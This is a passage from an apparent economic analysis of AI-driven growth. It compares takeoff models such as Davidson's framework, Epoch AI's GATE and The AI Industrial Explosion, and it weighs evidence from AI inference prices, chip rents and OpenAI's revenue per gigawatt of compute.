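Hardware costs in Hanson's model halve every two years, so h is about 0.35. His growth rates of 4.3 percent a year before machines replace workers and 45 percent afterwards then correspond roughly to α values of about 0.11 and slightly above 0.5. The match is only rough because his model has more inputs. If α rose to 0.75, output would nearly triple every year. If hardware costs took four years to halve, growth would be half as fast at any α. Output per unit of compute falls in all these cases, and the fixed supply of land in Hanson's model keeps α below 1.

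Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably put AI to work on the task within a year. Automating a task also requires enough compute to replace everyone who does it, so an AI that could do half of all tasks would automate very little if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

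Davidson's model, set out in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, has three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines physical capital, human labour and effective compute, which is the compute stock multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The economy reinvests part of its output in capital, chips and research, which leads to larger training runs and more automation. In his simulations, the median time from AI being able to do 20 percent of cognitive work to being able to do all of it is 3.6 years, counting only simulations in which it reaches that point before 2100.

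Output in this model rises much more slowly than AI work. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. A CES function with equal weights on cognitive labour and everything else has the same ceiling if σ is two thirds. Increasing cognitive labour 10-fold then raises output 2.3-fold, increasing it 100-fold raises output 3.3-fold, and increasing it 1,000-fold raises output 3.8-fold. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is only twofold.

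Davidson says that going from 100 billion to a trillion AI systems that can each do all cognitive work might increase GDP by much less than a factor of two. So he relies mainly on measures of what AI can do, and his 3.6-year figure is the time it takes to automate cognitive tasks. GDP could take longer to respond, and his GDP results leave out several possible delays.

In the model, investment jumps when people "wake up" to AI's economic potential. Compute can then grow for a while without earning enough to pay for itself. If spending on AI rises from 0.5 to 5 percent of output, it grows tenfold even if output stays flat. Such a rise can happen only once or twice before AI absorbs most of the economy's investment. A model with a wake-up can therefore produce several years of very fast compute growth whether returns are constant or diminishing. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff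 Speeds* introduces an online version in which users can enter their own parameters.

### Proportional output after full automation

*GATE*, Epoch AI's own model, also has an online version. At its default settings, output is

Y = Z × T^0.65 × B^0.35

B is physical capital other than compute, such as factories and machines, and Z is the level of technology, which stays constant. T is the labour that people and AI do together. It combines the amounts of work Tᵢ done on many equally important tasks:

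T = (average of Tᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

People can work on any task, and AI can add "digital workers", each doing the work of one person, to the tasks it has learned. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute each one needs, so for a given model the number is proportional to the compute assigned.

Extra compute can also automate new tasks. In GATE, automation begins once training compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional percentage of tasks until full automation.

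The default for ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. A 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, and the default is roughly the midpoint of the corresponding values of ρ. Users can choose any ρ from −5 to −0.2. The closer ρ is to zero, the more easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

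Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and people have moved to the other half. At the start, each automated task has as many digital workers as each remaining task has people. The number of digital workers then rises tenfold every year, while physical capital and the set of automated tasks stay the same. GATE's production function gives the growth rates in the table. The last column uses Jones and Tonetti's value of σ, 0.3, which makes tasks harder to substitute for one another.

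| | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.65 (σ = 0.61), default | ρ = −2.33 (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, year 1 | 94% | 63% | 21% |
| Output growth, year 2 | 65% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Output growth, year 3 | 43% | 4% | almost none |
| Highest output, compared with the start | 9.5 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |

Changing ρ from its default to −2.33 cuts growth in the first year by two thirds and nearly ends it in the second, even though the AI is just as capable and improves just as fast. In the full simulation, growth would not stop like this because the economy would also add physical capital and automate more tasks.

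The next table shows how much output rises when AI learns more tasks, if there are unlimited digital workers for the automated tasks and people again move to whatever work is left.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65, default | ρ = −2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 50 to 60% | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| From 80 to 90% | 15 times | 3.1 times | 1.9 times |

If each step takes a tenfold increase in training compute, the default setting implies that the elasticity of output with respect to training compute is 0.16 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. Returns rise as automation nears completion because automating another tenth of all tasks frees half of workers' time when 80 percent of tasks are already automated, but only a fifth when 50 percent are.

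This result depends on people being able to change jobs. In GATE's default setting, they do so instantly and without friction, which its documentation describes as relatively aggressive. In the alternative setting, workers whose task is automated never find other work, and going from 80 to 90 percent automation doubles output at the default ρ instead of tripling it.

Once AI can do every task, ρ no longer matters. As in Restrepo's proof, T becomes proportional to compute when digital workers far outnumber people. The exponents 0.65 and 0.35 add up to 1, so doubling both compute and physical capital doubles output, which the documentation calls "AK-style dynamics". Doubling compute while physical capital stays fixed would raise output by only 57 percent. The AK assumption in GATE therefore applies to compute and physical capital combined.

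Users can also add an input in fixed supply, such as land, with a weight of up to 0.3. The default weight is zero, which is partly why GATE reaches proportional output at its default settings. With a weight of 0.3, the elasticity of output with respect to compute and physical capital together would be 0.7 even after full automation.

Adjustment costs slow growth on the way there. Adding an amount I to physical capital in a year costs

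I + I² ÷ (2B)

if the adjustment timescale has its default value of one year. Expanding the stock by 10 percent costs only 5 percent more than the new capital is worth, but doubling it costs 50 percent more. An economy that spends the value of its entire stock on new capital gets 73 percent of that value and loses 27 percent. (GATE's list of parameters says that about 70 percent is lost, which does not match the formula.)

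### Research that speeds up growth

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek's *Feedback Loops in Innovation Networks* (2026) gives a condition for explosive growth in which reinvested output plays a part. GATE's parameters can illustrate how reinvestment and research combine. The growth rate of hardware efficiency H, the computation that a dollar of hardware performs in a year, is

growth rate of H ∝ (research spending)^0.14 ÷ H^0.077

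As in Restrepo's model of research, improvements get harder to find. If research spending grows at a steady rate g, hardware efficiency eventually grows at 0.14/0.077, or about 1.8, times g. GATE's documentation gives an exponent of 0.14 for spending on software research too, and 0.32 for how fast further improvements become harder. Algorithmic efficiency then grows at about 0.44 times g. (A table in the documentation lists the first software exponent as 0.0625, which lies outside the range given beside it and is probably a misprint.)

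To see whether growth can stay steady after full automation, suppose that output, physical capital and all spending on chips and research grow at rate g.

1. Spending on chips grows at g, each dollar buys 1.8g more computation every year, and better algorithms add 0.44g. The amount of AI work therefore grows at about 3.3g.
2. Output grows at 0.65 times the growth of AI work plus 0.35 times the growth of physical capital, or about 2.5g.
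3. Output therefore grows faster than the g we started with. The extra output pays for more chips and research, so growth accelerates.

With a fixed input of weight μ, the exponent on AI work becomes 0.65 − μ. By the same calculation, growth accelerates if μ is below about 0.45, as it is for every value GATE allows. So at these research parameters, diminishing returns from land or minerals alone would not prevent an acceleration. The loop is much weaker before full automation, because tasks that only people can do limit how much the extra AI work adds to output.

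Reinvestment matters because progress would keep slowing if research spending stayed constant. In GATE, hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5 percent a year and can reach at most 100,000 times its starting level. With constant research spending, growth would slow to about 11 percent a year by the time efficiency reached that limit.

The acceleration ends when hardware and algorithms reach their limits and efficiency stops improving. An economy without a fixed input then settles into steady AK growth. GATE's documentation bases the hardware limit on the physics of current chip technology but calls the limit for algorithms "highly speculative". Users can set that limit anywhere from 50 to 100 million times the starting level. A low limit would end the acceleration early, perhaps before most tasks were automated.

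### An economy that reproduces its own machines

GATE treats physical capital as a single stock. *The AI Industrial Explosion* instead uses American government statistics on 398 industries to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce all its machines and buildings if robots and AI did every job. It assumes no technological progress beyond what full automation requires.

A single industry shows how this works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements for worn-out equipment, which leaves 40 cents for expansion. If producing another dollar of output a year takes 50 cents of new capital, the growth rate is

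(1 − 0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

or a doubling every ten months or so. If the capital requirement doubled to one dollar, growth would halve to 0.4.

With many industries, x becomes a list of their outputs, and the equation is

x = Mx + Dx + gSx

Mx is the materials that production uses up, Dx is the replacements for worn-out capital, and gSx is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at rate g. The calculation finds the highest g for which all outputs are positive, and the mix of industries that allows it. All output goes into expansion at first, and consumption comes in later.

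In this model, every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero and no input can make up for a shortage of another. Output is still proportional to capital, because the economy can produce more of every input it needs. Doubling only the number of data centres would not raise output, and data centres account for 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix.

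The table shows how growth falls as the calculation adds more obstacles. The rates are for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance. They compound continuously, so a rate of 0.59 means output grows by about 80 percent in a year.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Industries pay for robots and compute | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
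| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| New equipment takes a month to enter use, structures six months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Replacing every worker with robots and chips reduces growth very little, because these cost little compared with the other capital that industry needs. The calculation assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four full-time employees. At today's wages, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Its earnings would fall as robots multiplied, but that would not change the growth rate, which depends on how many robots each industry needs and what it takes to build them.

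Resources are a more serious limit. If mining and drilling required twenty times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 (before construction delays) to 0.17. Oil is the main problem. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough capital for an economy five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, but only about 1,500 billion are recoverable with current technology. At the prices expected for 2030, powering the economy with solar panels and four-hour batteries would reduce growth to 0.45, and nuclear power would reduce it to 0.50. Output would still double in about a year and a half with either source.

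The assumption of constant returns holds for a few doublings, but each unit of output requires more capital as resources run down. The capital figures include equipment, buildings and public infrastructure but not land, which may be the hardest input to expand near existing cities and ports.

GATE's starting values look much less favourable to fast growth. It begins with $450 trillion of physical capital and $105 trillion of yearly output. Investing all of that output would expand the capital stock by about 21 percent after adjustment costs, or 15 percent after also subtracting wear. *The AI Industrial Explosion* has a higher initial rate of 0.61, even with factories running at their current hours, because it counts a narrower range of capital and moves production into the industries that reproduce themselves fastest. Machinery, for example, grows from 1.1 to 17 percent of output.

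For physical capital in GATE to grow at 0.59, yearly output would have to equal about 87 percent of the capital stock, nearly four times the starting ratio. This could happen if digital workers used existing factories much more fully. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also says the American economy would need several years to reach the best mix of industries, so the paper's growth rates are a poor guide to the first years after full automation.

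### A revenue rule without compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a simpler rule in its 2026 work. Revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. As a formula,

revenue = starting revenue × 10^(rise in the index ÷ 15)

Each additional point raises revenue by about 17 percent, so it doubles every four and a half points. The rule doesn't include compute or the price of AI work, so it is consistent with either constant or changing returns to compute.

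At the earlier estimate of 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI chips, revenue per chip would stay constant if the index rose by about 7.8 points a year, and a faster rise would increase it. If progress came only from training compute, the output elasticity for revenue would be the number of index points gained from ten times as much compute, divided by 15. A gain of 15 points would give an elasticity of 1, and a gain of 10 points would give 0.67.

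Extrapolating revenue in this way accounts for everything that affected past sales, such as new abilities, falling prices and wider adoption, but it doesn't show whether those forces will continue. A rise of 45 points would take revenue from $100 billion to $100 trillion a year, close to world output at the start of GATE's simulations. The rule must therefore fail at some point unless the economy also grows enormously.

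### The models compared

| Model | Is output proportional to compute? | Deciding parameter and default | Where the default comes from | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Never, because land is fixed | α of slightly over 0.5 once machines replace workers | Implied by his growth rate of 45 percent | At α = 0.75, output nearly triples every year |
| Davidson | No, while physical capital and technology are fixed | Substitution between cognitive labour and other inputs, with a ceiling of about fourfold | His production function for goods and services | With equal weights, σ = 0.5 lowers the ceiling to twofold |
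| *GATE* | After full automation, if physical capital grows too | ρ = −0.65 | Estimates for capital and labour | With half of tasks automated, ρ = −2.33 cuts first-year growth from 63 to 21 percent |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Assumed, if all other capital grows too | Capital needed per dollar of output | American industry statistics | Twenty times as much capital for mining and drilling cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.17 |
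| AI Futures Project | Not considered | 15 index points per tenfold rise in revenue | Its 2026 revenue rule | At 20 points per tenfold rise, a gain of 15 points raises revenue 5.6-fold |

### Disagreements over the parameters

GATE's default for ρ may be too optimistic. It comes from the kind of estimate that Jones and Tonetti treat only as an upper bound, because firms can change which tasks they automate. GATE already models the automation of new tasks separately, so its default could count the same flexibility twice. However, GATE does not allow ρ above zero, so users can't test an economy in which abundant work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others.

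According to the documentation, the model is meant for studying bottlenecks, and its single constant ρ is a simplification, since the relationship between human and AI labour is likely to be more complicated and to change over time. The documentation also states that there is very little evidence for many of the parameters in models like this, including those for research, automation and substitution.

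GATE may be too pessimistic because of how it treats technology. In the model, AI improves chips and algorithms but doesn't improve how factories or farms are run, although many economists see faster research as one of AI's main effects. Epoch AI replies that letting AI raise general productivity would often make output grow without limit, which GATE's method for choosing investments can't easily handle.

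Other simplifications make growth too fast. In the model, a single planner chooses all investment for the good of society, knows how much compute each task will require, and counts every benefit of research. Real companies capture only part of what their research is worth and may hesitate to invest when they don't know what AI will be able to do. Epoch AI therefore added two optional settings, one that makes research spending less effective and one that makes the planner uncertain whether AI will ever reach full automation.

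Effective compute, as a measure of AI, also doesn't distinguish cheaper AI from more capable AI. Better algorithms might halve the cost of tasks that AI can already do without enabling it to do new ones. GATE also leaves out the possibility that data could run short. Its documentation cites an estimate that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs above 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, which would slow the automation of new tasks.

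The amount of compute that replaces a person is even less certain. Davidson's report and *The AI Industrial Explosion* both use a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the human brain, but the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. In 2023, Davidson put the cost of renting that much compute at about $10 an hour. The newer chips and rental price in *The AI Industrial Explosion* bring it down to about 67 cents an hour, partly because AI now often runs on less precise arithmetic.

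At the central estimate, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. If matching the brain took a hundred times as much compute, the server would replace only one or two. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests a smaller change, in which robots and the compute to replace workers both cost ten times as much. Growth then falls from 0.79 to 0.46. A revision of the paper in May 2026 had already made the assumptions about robots and compute more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

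It concludes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. This follows if industry can also get enough land, permits and energy, which the calculation treats as available or only more expensive. But in GATE's production function, output depends heavily on the last tasks to be automated. With 90 percent of tasks automated, unlimited digital workers and fixed physical capital, an economy produces about 45 times as much as before automation at the default ρ, but only about 8 times as much at ρ = −2.33.

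Market data could help narrow these ranges, since wages, interest rates and chip prices respond to investors' expectations as well as to current output. GATE's planner assigns resources without markets, so the model does not predict any of these prices.

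## What the prices of AI output and of chips show

The price of AI output and the rent of an AI chip can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chip earns $2 an hour by doing 1,000 simple tasks at 0.2 cents each. A year later, better software lets it do 3,000 simple tasks an hour, but competition has cut their price to 0.04 cents, so they would bring in only $1.20. Meanwhile, a new model lets the same chip do ten harder tasks an hour, which sell for 28 cents each. The owner switches to the harder tasks and earns $2.80 an hour, 40 percent more than before, even though the price of the simple tasks has fallen by 80 percent.

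The price of the simple tasks is a fixed-capability price, the price of AI output of a fixed quality, tracked over time. It falls when chips and algorithms improve or when sellers accept lower profit margins. Because each chip also does more tasks than before, a fall in this price alone is weak evidence of what a chip is worth.

The rent of a given type of chip tends towards the value of the least valuable job that still gets a chip. Rents are therefore among the few published figures that reflect what one more unit of compute earns, rather than the average unit.

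### How fast the same output gets cheaper

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which customers could match an older model's score on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 could beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, and it cost 12 cents per million tokens. That is a fall of about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend line through the successive cheapest models gives a fall of 40-fold a year.

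The 21 price declines in Epoch AI's data range from 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of roughly 50-fold. The fastest declines cover the shortest periods. The price of matching GPT-4o on the same science questions fell from $7.50 to 12 cents between May and December 2024, and extending that pace to a full year gives the rate of about 900-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines may not persist.

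A model can cost less per token but use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. On a software benchmark it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from a rise of about 50 percent to a 32-fold fall. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

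Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much hardware and algorithms each contributed to the fall in costs. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. For these models, costs fell 4.6-fold a year on science questions and 4.7-fold on mathematics. They attribute about 1.4-fold of this to cheaper hardware and the remaining threefold or so to better algorithms. Costs fell faster when the comparison included proprietary models, especially in mathematics, perhaps because their sellers' profit margins shrank.

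These figures give a rough estimate of how revenue changed for a chip that kept doing the same work. After a year, better algorithms let it answer about 3.2 times as many science questions, but the price per question fell by a factor of 5.3, so its revenue dropped by about 40 percent. In mathematics, revenue dropped by about 70 percent. Owners could avoid such losses only by moving their chips to better-paid work.

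### Why the estimates disagree

If the price per token falls tenfold but a newer model writes three times as many tokens per answer, an answer becomes only 3.3 times cheaper. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), from the venture capital firm Wing VC, cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where the median prompt grew from about 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens between late 2023 and late 2025 and answers became three times as long. Some of this growth comes from customers giving models larger tasks, so it does not show how much more a given task costs.

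More tokens per task do not explain all of the disagreement. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year. This estimate measures the cost of completing tasks with the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, so it already accounts for longer answers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token fell only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

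Zhu's index averages over all models on sale. Zhu estimates each model's capability from benchmark scores, then calculates how the typical price at a given capability changed. Suppose one model costs $10, and a year later a rival offers the same quality for $1 while the first keeps its price. The lowest price has fallen tenfold, but the geometric mean of the two prices is about $3.20, so an average of this kind falls only about threefold. An index that follows each model's own price would not change, and Zhu found that such indices fell by only about 7 percent a year.

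But averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the level. In January 2025, fairly capable models were already very cheap, whereas Epoch AI's earlier data start when a given score was new and expensive.

The choice of months also has a large effect. Zhu's index fell in steps as companies released cheap new models, and February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall. Starting one month later reduces the estimated yearly fall from 40 to 35 percent. The index did not fall between January and July 2026. The capability scale is also open to doubt, because some models may have been trained on benchmark questions. Leaving out six suspect benchmarks hardly changes how the models rank, but it lowers the estimated fall to about 30 percent a year.

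Zhu's results for completed tasks are much less certain:

| Months covered | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | up 36% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | up 120% |
| March to July 2026 | down 38% |

The three rows also use different statistical methods, and none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. Zhu had only one count of tokens per task for each model, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. Zhu has since withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in the first version of the paper.

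Estimated prices also fall more slowly when researchers follow a market segment instead of a fixed level of quality. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. An economy model in 2026 is far better than one in 2023, so these rates leave out most of the improvement in quality. The next table gives the main estimates in the same unit.

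| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | Benchmark score, cheapest model | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, tasks | Performance, cheapest method | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, cheapest run | about 5- to 12-fold |
| Zhu | Estimated capability, average of all models | 1.7-fold |
| Du | Market segment | 1.6- to 1.9-fold |

The first three rows are the most relevant to a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. The last two are closer to what customers have experienced if they stay with one model until a better one appears at a similar price.

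### The best models have not become much cheaper

OpenAI's prices for its leading model fell for more than two years and then rose. The table combines Wing VC's figures with the September 2026 price list in *RealityBench* (2026).

| Model | Launch | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 |
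| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about $5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 |

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, so the prices here assume three input tokens for every output token. GPT-6 Astra costs $20 per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4, so the price of OpenAI's best model has fallen by less than half in three and a half years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also costs $20, while OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much. Claude Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less than the older Opus 5.

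The best model has become more expensive to use per task because it does more computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long command-line tasks and found that the total cost per solved task, including failed attempts, ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's attempts cost an average of $101 when they succeeded and $664 when they failed, so failures accounted for most of its cost per solved task. The two models solved different sets of tasks, so Hunyuan hy4 may not be able to replace Astra on a given task.

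Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that high running costs will persist. Companies increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers pay for the extra computation every time they use the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability still falls quickly. Both can be right if customers keep moving to the newest capability before it becomes cheap.

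Like the official price indices described earlier, fixed-capability prices leave out the gain from new abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a measure of the least spending at which a model reaches a target score. The measure has no finite value if the model cannot reach that score at any level of spending.

Many customers pay high prices for the best models when they could buy last year's quality for a fraction of the price, which shows that some have work valuable enough to justify the high prices. But a company can keep the price of a new model high by selling less of it, and list prices do not show how much it sells or what discounts it gives. These prices are therefore good evidence that valuable tasks for AI remain, but weak evidence of how many.

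### How buyers respond to lower prices

To infer the price elasticity of demand, ε, from usage data, we need to know how much of the growth in usage came from lower prices. Google processed 330 times as many tokens a month in May 2026 as in May 2024, according to company figures cited by Wing VC. If prices fell 13-fold a year, ε would be about 1.1, and if they fell 40 percent a year, as in Zhu's index, it would be about 5.7. Neither number is a sound estimate, because the models also improved and gained users over those two years, and many of the tokens came from free services such as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

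Data on paid use have the same problem. Wing VC reports that paid traffic on OpenRouter rose from 5 to 25 trillion tokens a week in six months. If this happened in the first half of 2026, when Zhu's index was not falling, lower prices can hardly explain it. More capable models, or customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere, are more likely causes. Wing VC argues that a tenfold price cut increased demand more than tenfold wherever customers pay, but it acknowledges that its figures combine different measures and are not a measured elasticity.

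In marketplace data, switching between models can also look like growth in total demand. Suppose a company that sells 100 million tokens a day cuts its price by 10 percent and then sells 130 million, an elasticity of about 3. If 25 million of the extra 30 million tokens replace rivals' tokens, only 5 million are new demand. If all its rivals also cut their prices by 10 percent, nobody would have a reason to switch, and total sales might rise by only about 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.5. This second elasticity determines how revenue changes when the whole industry adds compute.

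Even switching between models to save money appears limited. Wing VC cites survey data from the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which companies switched vendors to save money for only 11 percent of their AI workloads but moved 66 percent to the newest model within months. The share of workloads on open-source models fell from 19 to 13 percent, although these models cost far less. Zhu also cites research using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud that found large price differences between models of similar capability. These findings suggest that customers care about more than price when choosing a model, but they do not show how much more AI work customers would buy if every model became cheaper.

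The response also depends on how long customers have to adjust. A company may use no more tokens in the week after a price cut but build a new product around cheaper AI within a year. Other markets are a poor guide because the response varies so much between them. Epoch AI notes that more efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, whereas better fuel economy has mostly saved drivers money.

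Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025 are more useful here because they cover total demand over a full year. As calculated earlier, they imply that ε was at most about 1.3 unless the market for AI shrank. That limit depends on their estimates of output, which could be far off. If the limit is right, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would be at most about 0.23 with AI's abilities and efficiency unchanged.

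### What chips rent for

An H100 can do the same amount of arithmetic each year, so changes in its rent show how the value of a fixed amount of computation changes. The spot rent quoted earlier was about $1.90 an hour. Spot rents for AI chips reached a low in February 2026 and had risen by more than 40 percent by the summer. If H100 rents followed the general trend, they were about $1.35 an hour in February.

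Rents for the same chip also differ greatly by type of contract. The Amazon price in Milkweed's calculation was about $12 an hour for an H100, more than six times the spot rent. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice their spot rent. AI companies pay extra for large blocks of chips that are secure and always available. Comparing one year's cloud price with another year's spot rent could therefore make rents appear to have fallen a lot when neither price had changed.

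Rents for older chips should normally fall as better ones appear. If rents fell at the 30 percent a year that Gundlach and colleagues use for hardware costs, the rent of an H100 would drop about 16 percent in half a year. If the 40 percent rise took half a year, rents ended up about two thirds above that trend.

If enough newer chips are available, they limit the rent that owners can charge for an H100. Wing VC estimates that serving a typical large model costs about 20 cents per million tokens on the H100's generation of chips and 2 to 5 cents on the next, called Blackwell. If everyone could rent Blackwell chips, H100 owners would have to cut their rents by at least three quarters to compete for this work. Rents have risen instead, so newer chips are probably scarce. Blackwell's advantage may also be smaller for other kinds of work, and some of the cost figures come from companies that sell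 AI services.

Other evidence also points to a shortage. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Wing VC quotes Amazon's chief executive as saying that the company's cloud business "will still not have enough capacity to meet all the demand" in 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg as saying that other companies had offered to use Meta's compute "at a significant premium". Executives have an interest in describing demand as strong, so their statements are weaker evidence than the higher rents for ageing chips.

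### Shortage or rising value?

A shortage of chips partly explains their high marginal value, because scarce chips go only to valuable jobs. The rent is then a fair measure of what one more chip earns today, but not of what the millionth additional chip would earn.

Rents rose even though the supply of chips was growing. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated, AI compute expanded about 1.6-fold in half a year. If demand for AI work had stayed the same and algorithms had not improved, this growth would have lowered revenue per chip by about a third with an ε of 1.2, and by about 15 percent with an ε of 3. Assuming rents move in proportion to revenue per chip, a 40 percent rise in rents means that something else raised the value of a chip roughly 2-fold if ε is 1.2, or 1.6-fold if ε is 3.

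Better algorithms, new abilities and wider adoption could all have contributed to the rise in chip rents. The rise therefore suggests that AI had not run out of profitable uses by 2026. It does not support the AK assumption, because demand can grow faster than supply for several years even if each added chip, by itself, lowers the value of the rest.

Chip rents may also reflect investors' hopes about future earnings, since AI companies can use investors' money to rent chips for training. Rents could rise before AI work earned more if investors became more optimistic, and could fall quickly if they lost confidence.

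Higher token prices for the best models do not show whether output per unit of compute stays constant either. OpenAI's price for input tokens rose eightfold between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, far more than chip rents did. Most of that increase must come from larger models that need more computation per token, or from higher profit margins.

How long a shortage lasts depends on how quickly suppliers can increase production. Part of the recent growth in AI chip production came from factories that used to make chips for other devices, and that growth will end once AI takes nearly all the most advanced production. Memory is another constraint, and Epoch AI reports that it now makes up almost two thirds of the component costs of AI chips.

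Electricity limits how many chips can run but adds little to their cost. In the grid region that serves the largest American cluster of data centres, the price of guaranteed generating capacity, set at a yearly auction, rose more than elevenfold, to $333 per megawatt per day. For a chip that draws one kilowatt, that is about 1.4 cents an hour, less than 1 percent of an H100's spot rent. Data-centre owners could therefore pay far more for power if that got them connected sooner.

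Chip prices affect reinvestment as well as rents. Wing VC reports that Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs, so chips could become much cheaper if competitors expanded, though rents would probably fall too.

The total income from a chip also depends on how long it can be rented out and how its rent changes. At $1.90 an hour, an H100 in constant use brings in about $16,600 a year before electricity and maintenance. Over five years, the life Amazon now assumes for its AI servers, it would bring in about $83,000 if the rent held steady and about $46,000 if the rent fell by 30 percent a year.

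## What revenue and usage per unit of compute show

Company accounts provide the simplest evidence for constant returns to AI compute. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, compared the company's data-centre capacity in three successive years with its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. She concluded that revenue "directly tracks available compute".

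| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, gigawatts (GW) | 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1.9 |
| Run rate | $2 billion | $6 billion | over $20 billion |
| Run rate per GW | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue rose tenfold while its capacity rose 9.5-fold, so revenue grew as the 1.02 power of capacity (ln 10 ÷ ln 9.5), close to the exponent of 1 that the AK model predicts. The exponent is uncertain because Friar gives the 2023 values to only one digit. If OpenAI had between 0.15 and 0.25 GW that year and a revenue run rate between $1.5 and $2.5 billion, the exponent could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3.

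Companies can also make their revenue look higher by choosing which months' run rates to publish. To avoid this, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) uses revenue for whole calendar years, and gives $3.7 billion for OpenAI in 2024. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites $13.07 billion from an audited statement that OpenAI did not file publicly. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the statement, and the Financial Times verified it. Dividing each year's revenue by the average of capacity at the start and end of the year gives $9.3 billion per GW in 2024 and $10.5 billion in 2025, so the near-constant ratio does not depend on using run rates.

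### Revenue per FLOP and per unit of AI work

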